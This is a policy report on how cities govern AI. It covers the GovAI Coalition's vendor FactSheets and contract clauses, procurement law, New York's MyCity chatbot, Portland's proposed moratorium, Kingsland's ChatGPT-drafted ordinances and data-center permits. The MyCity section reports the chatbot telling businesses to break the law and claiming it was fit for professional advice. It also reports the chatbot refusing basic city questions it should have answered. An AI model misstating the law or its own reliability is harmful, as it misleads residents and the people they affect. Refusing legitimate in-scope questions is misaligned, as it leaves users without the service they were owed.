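### How San Jose organized other buyers

In 2023 San Jose's staff asked companies how their AI products handled privacy and data, and the companies were hesitant to answer. Colleagues in other governments had the same trouble, according to the GovAI Coalition's history of its founding. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that was comparing bids for translation software. One vendor would not share its accuracy rate because it considered the figure proprietary.

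San Jose invited other governments to work together, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023. This group became the GovAI Coalition. It had 140 member agencies by late January 2024, when Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024) presented its draft documents, and more than 850 by August 2025, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025). In April 2026, it had more than 900 agencies and 3,000 individual members, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026).

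The membership figures are a poor measure of how much buying power the coalition has pooled. Members mostly share documents and experience, and each still decides what to buy. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) presents the coalition's contract terms as templates that agencies may borrow and edit, although Polsky and Doty, one of whom worked for San Jose, expected that any vendor contracting with a member would have to accept them.

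Governments can also share contracts through cooperative purchasing, in which one government runs the competition and negotiates the contract, and others then use it without repeating the process. In early 2025, the GovAI Coalition and the company Pavilion opened an online hub for AI contracts (Andrews, 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*).

In April 2026 San Jose's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Macasero, in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*, reported that a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation would pay for the change and that federal approval would take about nine months. Board members will serve as individuals, not as representatives of their cities. The new organization plans to raise money from events, training and private sponsors, which is a risk if the sponsors also sell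 AI to its members. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, report that vendors may not sit on the coalition's procurement committee, which is one existing safeguard.

### What the AI FactSheet covers

The AI FactSheet is a form on which a vendor describes one product, and the coalition likens it to a nutrition label. On the template, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, vendors answer open-ended questions on these subjects:

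- **Purpose:** each function the product performs, and the setting the vendor built it for.
- **Data:** how the vendor trained the system, whether it obtained all the training data legally, and what data it used for testing.
- **Model:** a general description of the model, how often the vendor updates it, and whether a customer can stay on the current version.
- **Performance:** which metrics the vendor uses, its current results, and how a customer can monitor them.
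- **Weaknesses:** known biases, conditions in which the product works poorly, and the kinds of errors it makes.
- **Oversight:** whether a person can overwrite an output, how an agency reports a problem, and whether anyone has studied the product's bias or accuracy.

The question about updates is useful because it covers changes that may not show in a product's name. The question about the model is weaker because a vendor can answer "large language model" without identifying the developer or the version.

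The form also has no question about tests for dangerous abilities, the developer's internal use of the model, or protection of the model's parameters against theft. Even a complete and accurate FactSheet would therefore describe the deployed product and reveal little about how a frontier developer built the model inside it.

### What vendors write on it

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how the form works in practice. The study draws on 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, and on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

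Two researchers scored each FactSheet independently and then settled their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and a 3 meant substantive disclosure.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. They did much worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote that its model was trained on "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them.

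The FactSheets reported performance just as badly. Twenty-one contained no results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. One vendor claimed 90 percent accuracy in internal testing, but no vendor reported a test on a public dataset, so buyers could not repeat the tests or compare products. Other vendors gave business results, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. A city may well care about that, but it also needs to know whether the reports are correct.

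More specific questions might help. On the City of San José's *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, vendors describe accuracy, preferably in numbers such as false positive and false negative rates. It is harder to answer a question about error rates with a claim about saving time.

The interviews suggest that many vendors have reasons for being vague. They expect anything they write to a government to become public, and the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* from San Jose's GovAI Coalition warns them that it may. One vendor worried that a competitor would get its answers. Others had built their products on a model such as GPT-4 and could not describe its training data because they did not have that information.

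Buyers did not all want the same thing either. One city official did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem, while another was always thinking about the training data.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation with a vendor but cannot replace audits, pilots and testing. They advise the coalition not to certify products on the basis of FactSheets alone. The evidence for the gaps is strong, because anyone with the documents can check the scores. The evidence that FactSheets build useful relationships is weaker, because it comes mainly from people who were already dealing with the coalition, and the researchers volunteered there. They also did not track whether buyers who asked follow-up questions got the missing numbers.

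Participation has been disappointing too. In March 2024 the coalition hoped to have 200 completed FactSheets within a year, but in August 2025 it counted a little over 50.

### Turning answers into contract terms

Vendors have more reason to fill in a field if leaving it blank would lose them a sale. The coalition therefore also wrote a vendor agreement, which becomes legally binding when an agency attaches it to a purchase contract. It requires the vendor to complete a FactSheet and keep it current, and it adds ten provisions on responsible AI. The table lists five subjects the agreement covers and the details a city would still need to negotiate.

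| Clause | What the FactSheet already covers | What the city still has to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | The vendor's metrics and current results | A minimum result on the city's own data, and the consequence of missing it |
| Bias | Known biases and how the vendor manages them | Which groups to compare, and by which measure of fairness |
| Human oversight | Whether a person can overwrite an output | Which outputs a person must review before anyone acts on them |
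| Incident response | How an agency can report a problem | What counts as an incident, and how quickly the vendor must report one |
| Auditing | Whether anyone has studied the product, and whether the agency can see the study | Who may test the product, with what access, and after which updates |

A general template is least helpful for the last column. Polsky and Doty describe the bias clause as a duty to show that the vendor manages bias effectively. In Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, the answer depended on the measure of fairness. If a city does not choose a measure in advance, the vendor may choose one that makes its system look good.

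Ordinary contract terms can give these clauses some force. Under San Francisco's standard services contract, *City's Proposed Agreement Terms* (City and County of San Francisco, 2026), the city pays a contractor only after approving its work. If the contractor fails to deliver what it promised, the city can withhold payment while the contractor keeps working. The contract's general audit right is less suited to AI because it centers on accounting records, invoices and payrolls, which would not show whether a chatbot gives correct answers. A city should therefore bargain separately for the right to test the model.

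A contractor can also use AI without selling it, as when a consultant drafts a report with a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms* (2026), an annex from the Washington, DC, area's transit agency (WMATA), covers both cases because it applies to a contractor's "provision or use" of AI.

Such terms still seem to be uncommon. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these, 77 percent were boilerplate, 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, 3 percent with cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. The percentages are a crude measure because one strong audit clause can protect a buyer better than ten weak ones. But with so few provisions on fairness, many buyers probably have nothing to enforce.

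### Amsterdam's clauses and the European Union's

Amsterdam began developing standard clauses for buying algorithms in 2018, before it opened its register. They divide a supplier's duties into three kinds of openness:

- **Procedural transparency** means explaining the choices and data behind the system.
- **Technical transparency** means letting the city or its auditor examine the inner workings, including the code if necessary.
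- **Explainability** means helping the city tell a resident how the system reached a particular result.

The separate rule for technical details sensibly addresses the fear of competitors that American vendors describe, because a supplier can show its code to an auditor without publishing it. With a public FactSheet, the supplier has to either publish the details or withhold them entirely.

The EU model clauses were developed from Amsterdam's. Legal experts drafted them, and public buyers' networks reviewed them with the European Commission's department for industry, according to Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*. They follow the structure of the EU's AI Act, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes a 12-step risk management process that both versions contain.

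Amsterdam's clauses mostly cover what the supplier must disclose, while the EU's cover in more detail how the supplier must build and monitor the system. The April 2023 draft, the Public Buyers Community's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023), also defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as unintended uses that one could expect from ordinary human behavior. This is useful for chatbots because a city can predict that employees will use them for tasks the supplier never mentioned.

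The EU clauses are voluntary and are not a complete contract. According to the Public Buyers Community's *AI Procurement Clauses template High Risk* (2023), they leave out intellectual property, acceptance of the product, payment, delivery times and liability. A city could prove that its supplier had broken a clause and still have no agreed remedy unless the main contract provided one. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, also stresses how much the clauses omit. Experts updated the clauses in March 2025 to match the final AI Act, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*.

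Stricter wording would not fix everything. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A software company that rents its model from OpenAI cannot promise that a city can inspect OpenAI's training data.

### AI that arrives without a tender

Standard clauses only help if somebody negotiates a contract. Johnson et al. (2024) interviewed employees in seven US cities and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional purchasing process. An employee can open a free chatbot account in a few minutes, and no purchasing officer will see a bill. A department can also buy a subscription that costs less than the amount at which the city requires competing bids.

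Cities can also acquire AI through contracts they already have. A city may have bought its email, permit or records software years ago, and the vendor may now add an AI assistant to it. Kim and Kesari report that governments acquire AI partly by renewing such broader technology contracts. They used a national dataset, compiled by the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in which the average contract lasted seven years. Many current contracts must therefore date from before chatbots became common, when few buyers would have thought to ask for a say over chatbots.

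Cooperative contracts make the first negotiation especially important. In the same dataset, more than four in five state AI contracts came through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing program run by an association of state procurement officials. If the lead state leaves out a right to audit, every government that joins the contract may go without one. A good clause could also reach governments that have no AI experts.

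The GovAI Coalition's template *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) requires an AI review for "all new technology procurements" that involve an AI system. An AI feature added to software a city already uses might not count as a new procurement. Cities could close this gap by requiring vendors to notify them and provide a new FactSheet before turning on an AI feature, and to let the city keep it off. That would not help with free tools, which a city can control only through rules for its staff.

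### How much buying power do 900 agencies have?

Some arithmetic shows roughly how much pressure the coalition could put on a frontier developer. The spending figure here is an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that 900 agencies each spent $500,000 a year on AI and bought all of it from Anthropic:

900 × $500,000 = $450 million a year.

Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. Together, the agencies would account for about 1 percent of that, and a single agency for about 0.001 percent. For the agencies to reach 10 percent together, each would have to spend more than $5 million a year.

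Even 1 percent is probably too high. Kim and Kesari give a median value of about $1 million for the state contracts in EPIC's dataset, or about $140,000 a year over the average seven-year term, although an agency may have several contracts. The agencies would also split their money among several developers, and much of it would go to software vendors and cloud companies.

Governments can influence a developer through its reputation as well as its revenue. A developer may want a well-known city as a customer because others will follow its example, and a public refusal by hundreds of governments would be embarrassing. But a customer worth 1 percent of revenue can mostly expect concessions that are easy for the developer to make.

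Some standard clauses are well worth having. A developer can promise not to train on a city's data, to give notice before it changes the model, to provide logs that the city can keep, and to supply the safety report for the exact version it sells. None of these promises would require it to build a different model. Polsky and Doty argue that technology companies dislike making separate products for separate jurisdictions, so a shared standard among cities could spread to other customers.

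The same reluctance makes more ambitious demands unlikely to succeed. A developer that trains one model for the whole world will not cancel or delay a training run to keep 1 percent of its revenue, and it will not let a group of cities decide how its engineers use an unreleased model. If it refuses, the cities can only buy elsewhere, and the training will continue.

The coalition of cities has the most leverage over small companies that sell mainly to local governments. But those companies often know little about the frontier models inside their products, so they can disclose little about how the models were developed.

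The federal government is a much bigger customer, with nearly $700 billion a year in purchases of all kinds, and it has tried to use its buying power. A draft contract clause in 2026 would have given the government an irrevocable license to use AI systems for "any lawful government purpose", according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). That would have weakened a developer's ability to refuse uses it considered dangerous. EPIC (2026) reported in August that the revised draft no longer required systems to produce outputs for all lawful purposes. A large buyer can therefore make far more serious demands than a group of cities can, but those demands will not necessarily be for more safety.

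### When a purchasing rule becomes regulation

A city that could spend enough to put pressure on a developer would still face a legal limit. Courts give a city less freedom as a market participant when it uses its purchases to control what a company does outside the contract.

Wisconsin's blacklist of repeat labor-law violators is the clearest example of a purchasing rule that a court treated as regulation. Companies with three violations within five years went on the list for three years. The state conceded that it wanted to deter lawbreaking, so the US Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) that federal labor law preempted the rule.

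In the Boston Harbor case, by contrast, the agency had a practical interest in the work, because it wanted ten years without strikes. The labor agreement applied only to that project, and a private owner might have wanted the same terms. A contractor that disliked them could decline the job without losing its other business with the state.

Massachusetts lost the next major case, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). The state had barred its agencies, with some exceptions, from buying from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. Congress passed its own sanctions a few months later and gave the president discretion to adjust them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the state law interfered with that discretion. It also repeated its view from *Gould* that a state cannot avoid preemption simply by acting through its spending.

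Baltimore had more success with a similar aim. In 1986 it passed ordinances requiring its employees' pension funds to sell their investments in companies doing business in South Africa, to protest apartheid. Maryland's highest court upheld the ordinances in 1989, finding that the city was participating in the market, that the effect on South Africa was indirect, and that federal sanctions did not preempt local divestment.

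Investing may be legally safer than purchasing, because Baltimore was managing its own assets and was not setting conditions for contractors. But a city should not rely too heavily on Baltimore's victory, because *Crosby* came 11 years later and from a higher court, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the local measures against apartheid.

These cases suggest how courts might treat different demands on an AI company. The answers in the table are predictions, since none of the cases involved AI.

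| Demand | Would a developer agree? | How strong is the city's legal position? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product must pass a test on the city's own questions before the city pays | Probably | Strong, because the city is judging what it buys |
| The developer may not train on the city's data | Probably | Strong, because the data belongs to the contract |
| The developer must supply safety test results for the model it sells | Probably, if the results are public or the city can keep them confidential | Fairly strong, because the results describe the product |
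| An outside auditor must review all the developer's training runs | Very unlikely | Weak, because most runs have nothing to do with the purchase |
| The city will not buy anything from a company that trains models above a certain size | No, so the city would have to buy elsewhere | Weakest, because it resembles Wisconsin's blacklist |

The legal objection to the last two would be stronger if Congress passed a law on frontier developers. *Gould* and *Crosby* both depended on a conflict with a federal law, and Congress is still debating one for frontier AI. The current drafts would preserve some procurement rules, but a judge could decide that a blacklist was not really about procurement.

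The commerce clause of the Constitution sets a separate limit that does not depend on a federal statute. In 1980 Alaska offered state-owned timber for sale on the condition that the buyer process it in Alaska. In the resulting 1984 Supreme Court decision, four justices wrote that a state may not use a contract to regulate a market beyond the one in which it is trading. A developer could make a similar argument against a city that bought a chatbot and claimed a say in how every later model is trained.

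State law may be a more immediate problem. Many states require cities to give certain contracts to the lowest responsible bidder, which makes it risky to reject a cheap product because of how its developer behaves elsewhere. In California, a developer could also argue that a city's purchasing rule is a local regulation of frontier models, which the state has preempted. The city would have a stronger defense if it wrote its safety requirements into its product specifications and applied them to every bidder.

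## New York's MyCity chatbot and the control of generative AI in city hall

New York City had full control of the chatbot it built for business owners, and could switch it off without any leverage over a developer because it ran on the city's own website. Anyone could check the chatbot's answers by typing in a question. Even so, it stayed online for 22 months after journalists showed that it was advising people to break the law.

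### The launch and the wrong answers

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, a portal meant to put the city's services in one place. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

Reporters from The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the chatbot and published the results with the local newsroom THE CITY in March 2024. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) and its follow-up articles include these three errors:

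| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must landlords accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | With some exceptions, landlords may not discriminate by lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance |
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | Employers may not take workers' tips |
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | A city law enacted in 2020 forbids it |

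Quartz pointed out that the city's website had the correct rule on rental assistance and dated it to 2008. Ten members of The Markup's staff asked the chatbot about housing vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz later got a different answer to the rental assistance question.

These errors could hurt people who never used the chatbot. A landlord who believed it might turn away a family with a housing voucher, and an employer might take part of a waiter's pay. There is no good evidence of how many people followed the bad advice.

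### Why official pages did not prevent the errors

A chatbot that draws on a set of documents usually works in four steps:

1. Developers split the documents into short passages and convert each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.
2. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks out the few passages that match it best.
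3. It sends those passages to a language model together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from several likely ones.

The second step can fail if the right rule is missing from the collection or the software picks a passage on a related subject. A question about vouchers might bring up a page on leasing a shop. The fourth step can fail even when the software has found the right passage. The model may overlook an exception or rely on what it learned in training, much of which describes places with different laws. Many American landlords may legally refuse vouchers, so the model could plausibly answer that New York landlords may too, which is wrong.

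The design also explains why answers vary. The model's choice among likely words usually involves some chance, and a small change in a question can bring up different passages. City auditors later found that "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" produced no useful answer, while the same question ending in "5 year old kid" produced a detailed one. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the answer. The auditors warned that this could put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

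Outside testers can't tell which step caused a particular error, but the city's technology staff could have found out by checking which passages the model received.

### Disclaimers and a decision to carry on

Days after the first report, Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). He kept the chatbot online and said the city would fix it and end up with "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that improved after its early days. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to keep it online "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

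The city changed the page's warnings to say that the chatbot was a beta product, meaning one still in testing, and that users should check its answers against the links it provided and not treat them as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said that it was.

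The warning also undercut the chatbot's purpose, since a shop owner who has to check every answer against the linked page could have started with a search engine. The MapQuest comparison isn't convincing, because a driver soon notices a missing road, but a landlord may not learn that he broke the law until a tenant complains.

The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025, a year after the first reports of errors, it then expanded the chatbot to cover general city services.

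### What the comptroller's audit found

The next thorough public examination came from the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, published on 30 December 2025, covers the whole portal.

Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, about 0.6 percent of spending on the MyCity portal. The cost of running the chatbot is unclear. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which managed MyCity, had spent more than $100 million on the portal through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors, and it wanted another $81 million.

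For that money, residents got an online childcare application and some shared account features, but much of the rest linked to existing city websites. One contractor received $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents for months, but the office never produced evidence that the contractor had delivered them.

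The office disagreed with all seven audit recommendations. It said it had developed MyCity in stages and had never expected a fixed plan from the contractor. Developing software in stages is a respectable method, but the contracts listed the plans among the work the city was buying.

On the chatbot, the auditors and the office reached very different figures from the same feedback. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, only about 35 a day. Seventy people rated an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of them gave a thumbs down. The auditors calculated

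50 ÷ 70 = 71 percent negative.

The office divided by all responses instead, which gives

50 ÷ 2,200 = about 2.3 percent negative.

Neither figure measures accuracy. People who rate an answer may be more annoyed than most users, so 71 percent probably overstates dissatisfaction. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied. It also misses the most dangerous errors, since a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

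The office also claimed accuracy above 95 percent. The auditors counted every question asked and recalculated the figure as 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025. They also doubted the underlying reports, which recorded no inconsistent answers even though the auditors' own tests had easily found some. The audit gives examples of these answers but no error rate.

By then, many of the failures were refusals. The chatbot sometimes said that it had no information about trash collection or business licenses because its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics". In the office's own review, it failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered, including who the mayor was. A refusal is safer than false legal advice, but a city information service that can't answer basic questions isn't very useful.

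### Who could have stopped it

Journalists found the fault by asking ordinary questions, which city staff could have done before the launch. In a few days, lawyers could have written 100 common questions from business owners, agreed on the right answers, and put each question to the chatbot ten times. The office told the auditors that it had tested the chatbot, but its evidence was a one-page summary from 2023, with no record of whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

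The officials in charge were also enthusiastic about the project. Shortly before The Markup's report, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust" and that government must not lose that trust "even one time". A co-founder of Nuvalence, a company that worked on the chatbot, said on the same panel that Kim's team always asked how to "get to yes". Nobody involved had the job of rejecting the project. Adams could have closed the chatbot at any time, but that would have meant admitting that something he launched had failed. The comptroller's office could only recommend changes, and it did so 21 months after the news reports.

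Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, had no attachment to the chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* reports that a member of his transition team had read the reporting on it and suggested cutting it to save money. Mamdani announced the closure late that month while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, or about 0.004 percent of the gap. He acknowledged that the saving couldn't close the gap, and the chatbot was more useful to him as an example of waste under Adams. It was offline by 4 February.

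The reporting led to the closure, but only after an election brought in a mayor who gained by acting on it. If Adams had stayed in office, the chatbot might well still be running. A city that wants to act faster could set an accuracy threshold before launch and require staff to suspend any tool that falls below it.

### New York's rules for its own AI

Mamdani closed the MyCity chatbot but left most of the city's other AI in use. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* describes the city's use of AI in July 2026. City agencies must report the algorithmic tools they used in the previous year, and the technology office publishes a list. According to the 2025 report, at least one agency and four mayoral offices used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and suggesting interview questions. The city's 311 app uses Microsoft's AI to match a resident's photo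 to the right service request. Other tools help check complaints about idling vehicles, and the transportation department is expanding a trial of sensors that analyze street traffic.

An annual list, like Amsterdam's register, can leave out how often a tool is wrong. The City Council tried to go further in 2025 with a group of laws known as the GUARD Act. One creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks, and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. Another requires the office to set binding citywide standards for privacy, fairness and transparency. These laws are separate from the council's 2026 bills on companies that train frontier models.

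The office was due by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but in July there was no sign of the office. Six people would be an improvement on San Francisco's single administrator for surveillance technology, though New York's government is far larger. A complaints process would have given The Markup's readers an official place to report the chatbot's mistakes. It is less clear whether the office could have blocked the launch.

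Mamdani has also tried to reduce the city's dependence on contractors. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"* (2026) announced five teams of engineers, designers and researchers who will build tools with city agencies. In-house staff can more easily examine each step of a chatbot and fix it. But the technology office was in charge of MyCity, so hiring engineers won't help unless someone is willing to stop a bad project.

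### Portland's proposed moratorium

In Portland, Oregon, the dispute is over whether to pause new AI in city government. Council President Jamie Dunphy wants a moratorium of about a year. Under it, the city could not buy new AI tools or adopt free ones, according to 610 KONA's *Portland Eyes New Limits on Data Centers, Information Tech- AI- Growth*. The city would honor existing contracts but not renew them, and would have to disclose how it uses AI. The council could grant exemptions.

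Dunphy argues that residents have to trust the city with details of their lives, but that it lacks the "guardrails" to protect their privacy and civil rights (Zielinski, in *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software*). According to the City of Portland, the council has already passed an ordinance directing the city to create an Office of Data and Privacy, whose work includes the risks of reusing personal information in large language models.

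The most detailed case against the moratorium is a letter to the council from a Substack writer, brianowendoff380627 (2026). He points out that Portland already has an administrative rule on AI, a team that reviews proposed uses and a steering committee for the riskiest ones. By his account, the city is trying software that checks simple building plans and a system that shortens waits on its non-emergency phone line. A freeze could delay these projects while the city is short of money. He would rather the city write the existing protections into its code and audit each bureau's compliance.

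He is right that a pause doesn't test anything. If nobody spends the year writing standards and checking tools against them, Portland will face the same choices in December 2027. The ban on renewals could also cause trouble with ordinary software, because so many office programs now include AI features.

But one of his own examples supports Dunphy's position. The city had approved Microsoft's Copilot assistant for its staff but excluded police personnel. In October the newspaper Street Roots reported that police and technology staff had met at least eight times to evaluate and plan for police use of Copilot. Planning for a change doesn't break the rule, but the council has good reason to want a vote before officials relax it.

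Police work is also where a blanket pause could do the most harm. The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026) reports that the ordinance would restrict the expansion of a police trial that scans suspects' devices for child sexual abuse material. A narrow exemption with its own privacy rules would be better than stopping that work or exempting the police entirely.

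Portland's school board, which is separate from the city, offers a more practical model. According to Willamette Week's *School Board Pauses Generative Artificial Intelligence in PPS* (2026), the board voted unanimously in June to pause the expansion of generative AI in the district's schools and gave staff 120 days to list every use, contract, cost and transfer of data to a vendor. Until the board adopts a policy, it must approve every contract for generative AI, so a vendor can't avoid a vote by keeping its price below the usual threshold of $150,000.

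Seattle has slowed its adoption of AI chatbots without a formal moratorium. *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption* (Sanford, 2026) reported that by March 2026 only two chatbots, Copilot and a support tool for mapping software, had passed the city's required privacy and security review. The city council has asked for quarterly reports on AI use.

Portland's council was due to consider Dunphy's proposal in December (Z100 Portland's *Portland City Council To Consider AI Pause* (2026)). It was still a proposal at the start of the month.

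### Kingsland, where nobody bought anything

Even a ban on free software works only if someone notices that the software is being used. In Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, city manager Lee Spell used a free ChatGPT account for almost three years. No vendor bid for the work, and the council never received a bill.

The use became public because journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments. Spell gave him the account's entire history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how Spell heard talk of a possible data center, gave ChatGPT another Georgia county's draft rules, and asked for a Kingsland version. He had a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, and one member praised the work but said he didn't know who had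 put it together.

Parts of the ordinance didn't fit Kingsland. It referred to a heavy industrial zoning district that the city reportedly doesn't have. It also let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, though nobody seems to have decided that Spell should have this power. Kingsland normally gives it to the planning commission or council, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

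An earlier ordinance to prevent contaminated water from flowing back into the public supply had a similar problem. Spell asked ChatGPT for it in one sentence, then answered "yes" as it offered a fuller version, a fee schedule and a guide. The council adopted the package almost word for word two weeks later. The city's water superintendent had read the ordinance beforehand but later didn't recognize its $50 inspection fee. He said a $25 annual charge was a mistake because residents were supposed to pay it only once.

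ChatGPT did not cause every failure in Kingsland. In April, an environmental group told Spell that the council had passed the data center ordinance without the public hearing that state law requires for zoning decisions. Spell told Transformer that a hearing may not have been necessary, because the ordinance didn't explicitly amend the zoning code. But he had asked ChatGPT to reword his reply to the group so that it didn't sound as if the city had broken the law. In May, the council repealed the ordinance 4–0 and stopped accepting data center applications for a year.

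Spell says a person reviews every ordinance, but the water fees show that a reviewer may correct the grammar and still miss a policy choice that no official made. When Hsieh asked about the reasoning behind part of a resolution pausing apartment construction, Spell replied that he would have to ask GPT, according to El País' *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*.

Kingsland is one unusually well-documented case, so it can't show how common the practice is. Most of the governments Hsieh contacted had refused, were still searching, or had sent only a few screenshots.

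An ordinance that Centralia, Missouri, passed in September 2026 requires city employees to verify anything that generative AI produces and lets the city discipline or fire those who go beyond the uses their supervisors allow (KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* (2026)). Such rules might have caught the nonexistent zoning district, but they would have done less about the other problems, because in Kingsland the person using ChatGPT was in charge of the staff. A council could protect itself by requiring officials to disclose when AI has drafted an ordinance and to name a person who can explain every fee, distance and new power in it.

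## Data-center permits as leverage over AI developers

Kingsland's ordinance was badly drafted, but its council was using one of the strongest powers an American city has. A data center needs land, a lot of electricity and often a lot of water for cooling. Cities usually decide what owners may build on the land, and many sell the water. They have less control over electricity because most of it comes from private utilities that states regulate, although some cities, such as Memphis, own their utility. A city could try to use these powers to influence how companies develop AI, as well as how their buildings affect the neighbors.

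### What a city can require

If zoning allows a use outright, an owner who meets the published standards may build. A city can instead require a special permit, often called a conditional use permit, or a zoning change for each site. Officials then decide on every project and can attach conditions. The City of Spokane (2026) lists distance from homes, water use, road access and grid capacity among the subjects a city can cover.

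On 12 November 2026 the Minneapolis City Council rejected a complete ban on data centers, 6–7, and then passed a set of limits, 7–6, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council approves regulations for data centers*. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, so it never took effect, but it is a good example of how much a city can ask for. FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor* and McLaughlin, in *Limits on size, location of data centers in Minneapolis narrowly approved*, describe these terms:

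| Subject | What the ordinance required | Likely local concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Existing downtown buildings only, above the second floor, and never as a building's main use | Empty streets and lost space for other uses |
| Size | No more than 150,000 square feet of servers, cooling units and similar equipment | Demand on the power grid |
| Energy | Renewable energy credits for any center above 50,000 square feet | Pollution from power plants |
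| Noise | A plan for reducing sound, and equipment at least 20 feet from exterior walls or 100 feet from residential space | Disturbance to neighbors |
| Disclosure | Energy, water and generator use | Strain on utilities, and exhaust |
| Decommissioning | A plan for a site that stops operating | Abandoned equipment |

None of these terms concerns AI models. A late amendment came closer to that subject by requiring each new data center to have a council-approved overlay district, an extra layer of zoning rules. Council member Aurin Chowdhury said this would let members consider a center's specific use, such as "whether it is a data center for AI surveillance technology", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Under the mayor's original plan for downtown, the council could not have rejected a project solely because residents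 opposed it, according to *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* (2026), a council member's newsletter.

Frey was willing to sign the other rules. He objected that separate votes would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to a ban, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). On 20 November the council voted 7–5 to override his veto, two votes short of the nine it needed. A temporary moratorium expired the next day, and the council planned to vote on a new ordinance on 17 December, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* page.

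KJRH (2026) reported that Tulsa's council voted unanimously on 2 December to extend its moratorium to 31 March. Nashville's council was considering making operators guarantee decommissioning plans as the city's six-month moratorium was ending, according to NewsChannel 5.

### Why a condition on model safety would be hard to defend

Suppose Minneapolis allowed a data center to open only if an independent auditor approved every model that a company trained there. The developer would probably begin a legal challenge by citing a line of US Supreme Court cases about what governments may demand in return for a permit.

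The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay for private property it takes. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The agency said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Supreme Court found that a path along the beach would not restore that view, so the agency was trying to get the path without paying for it.

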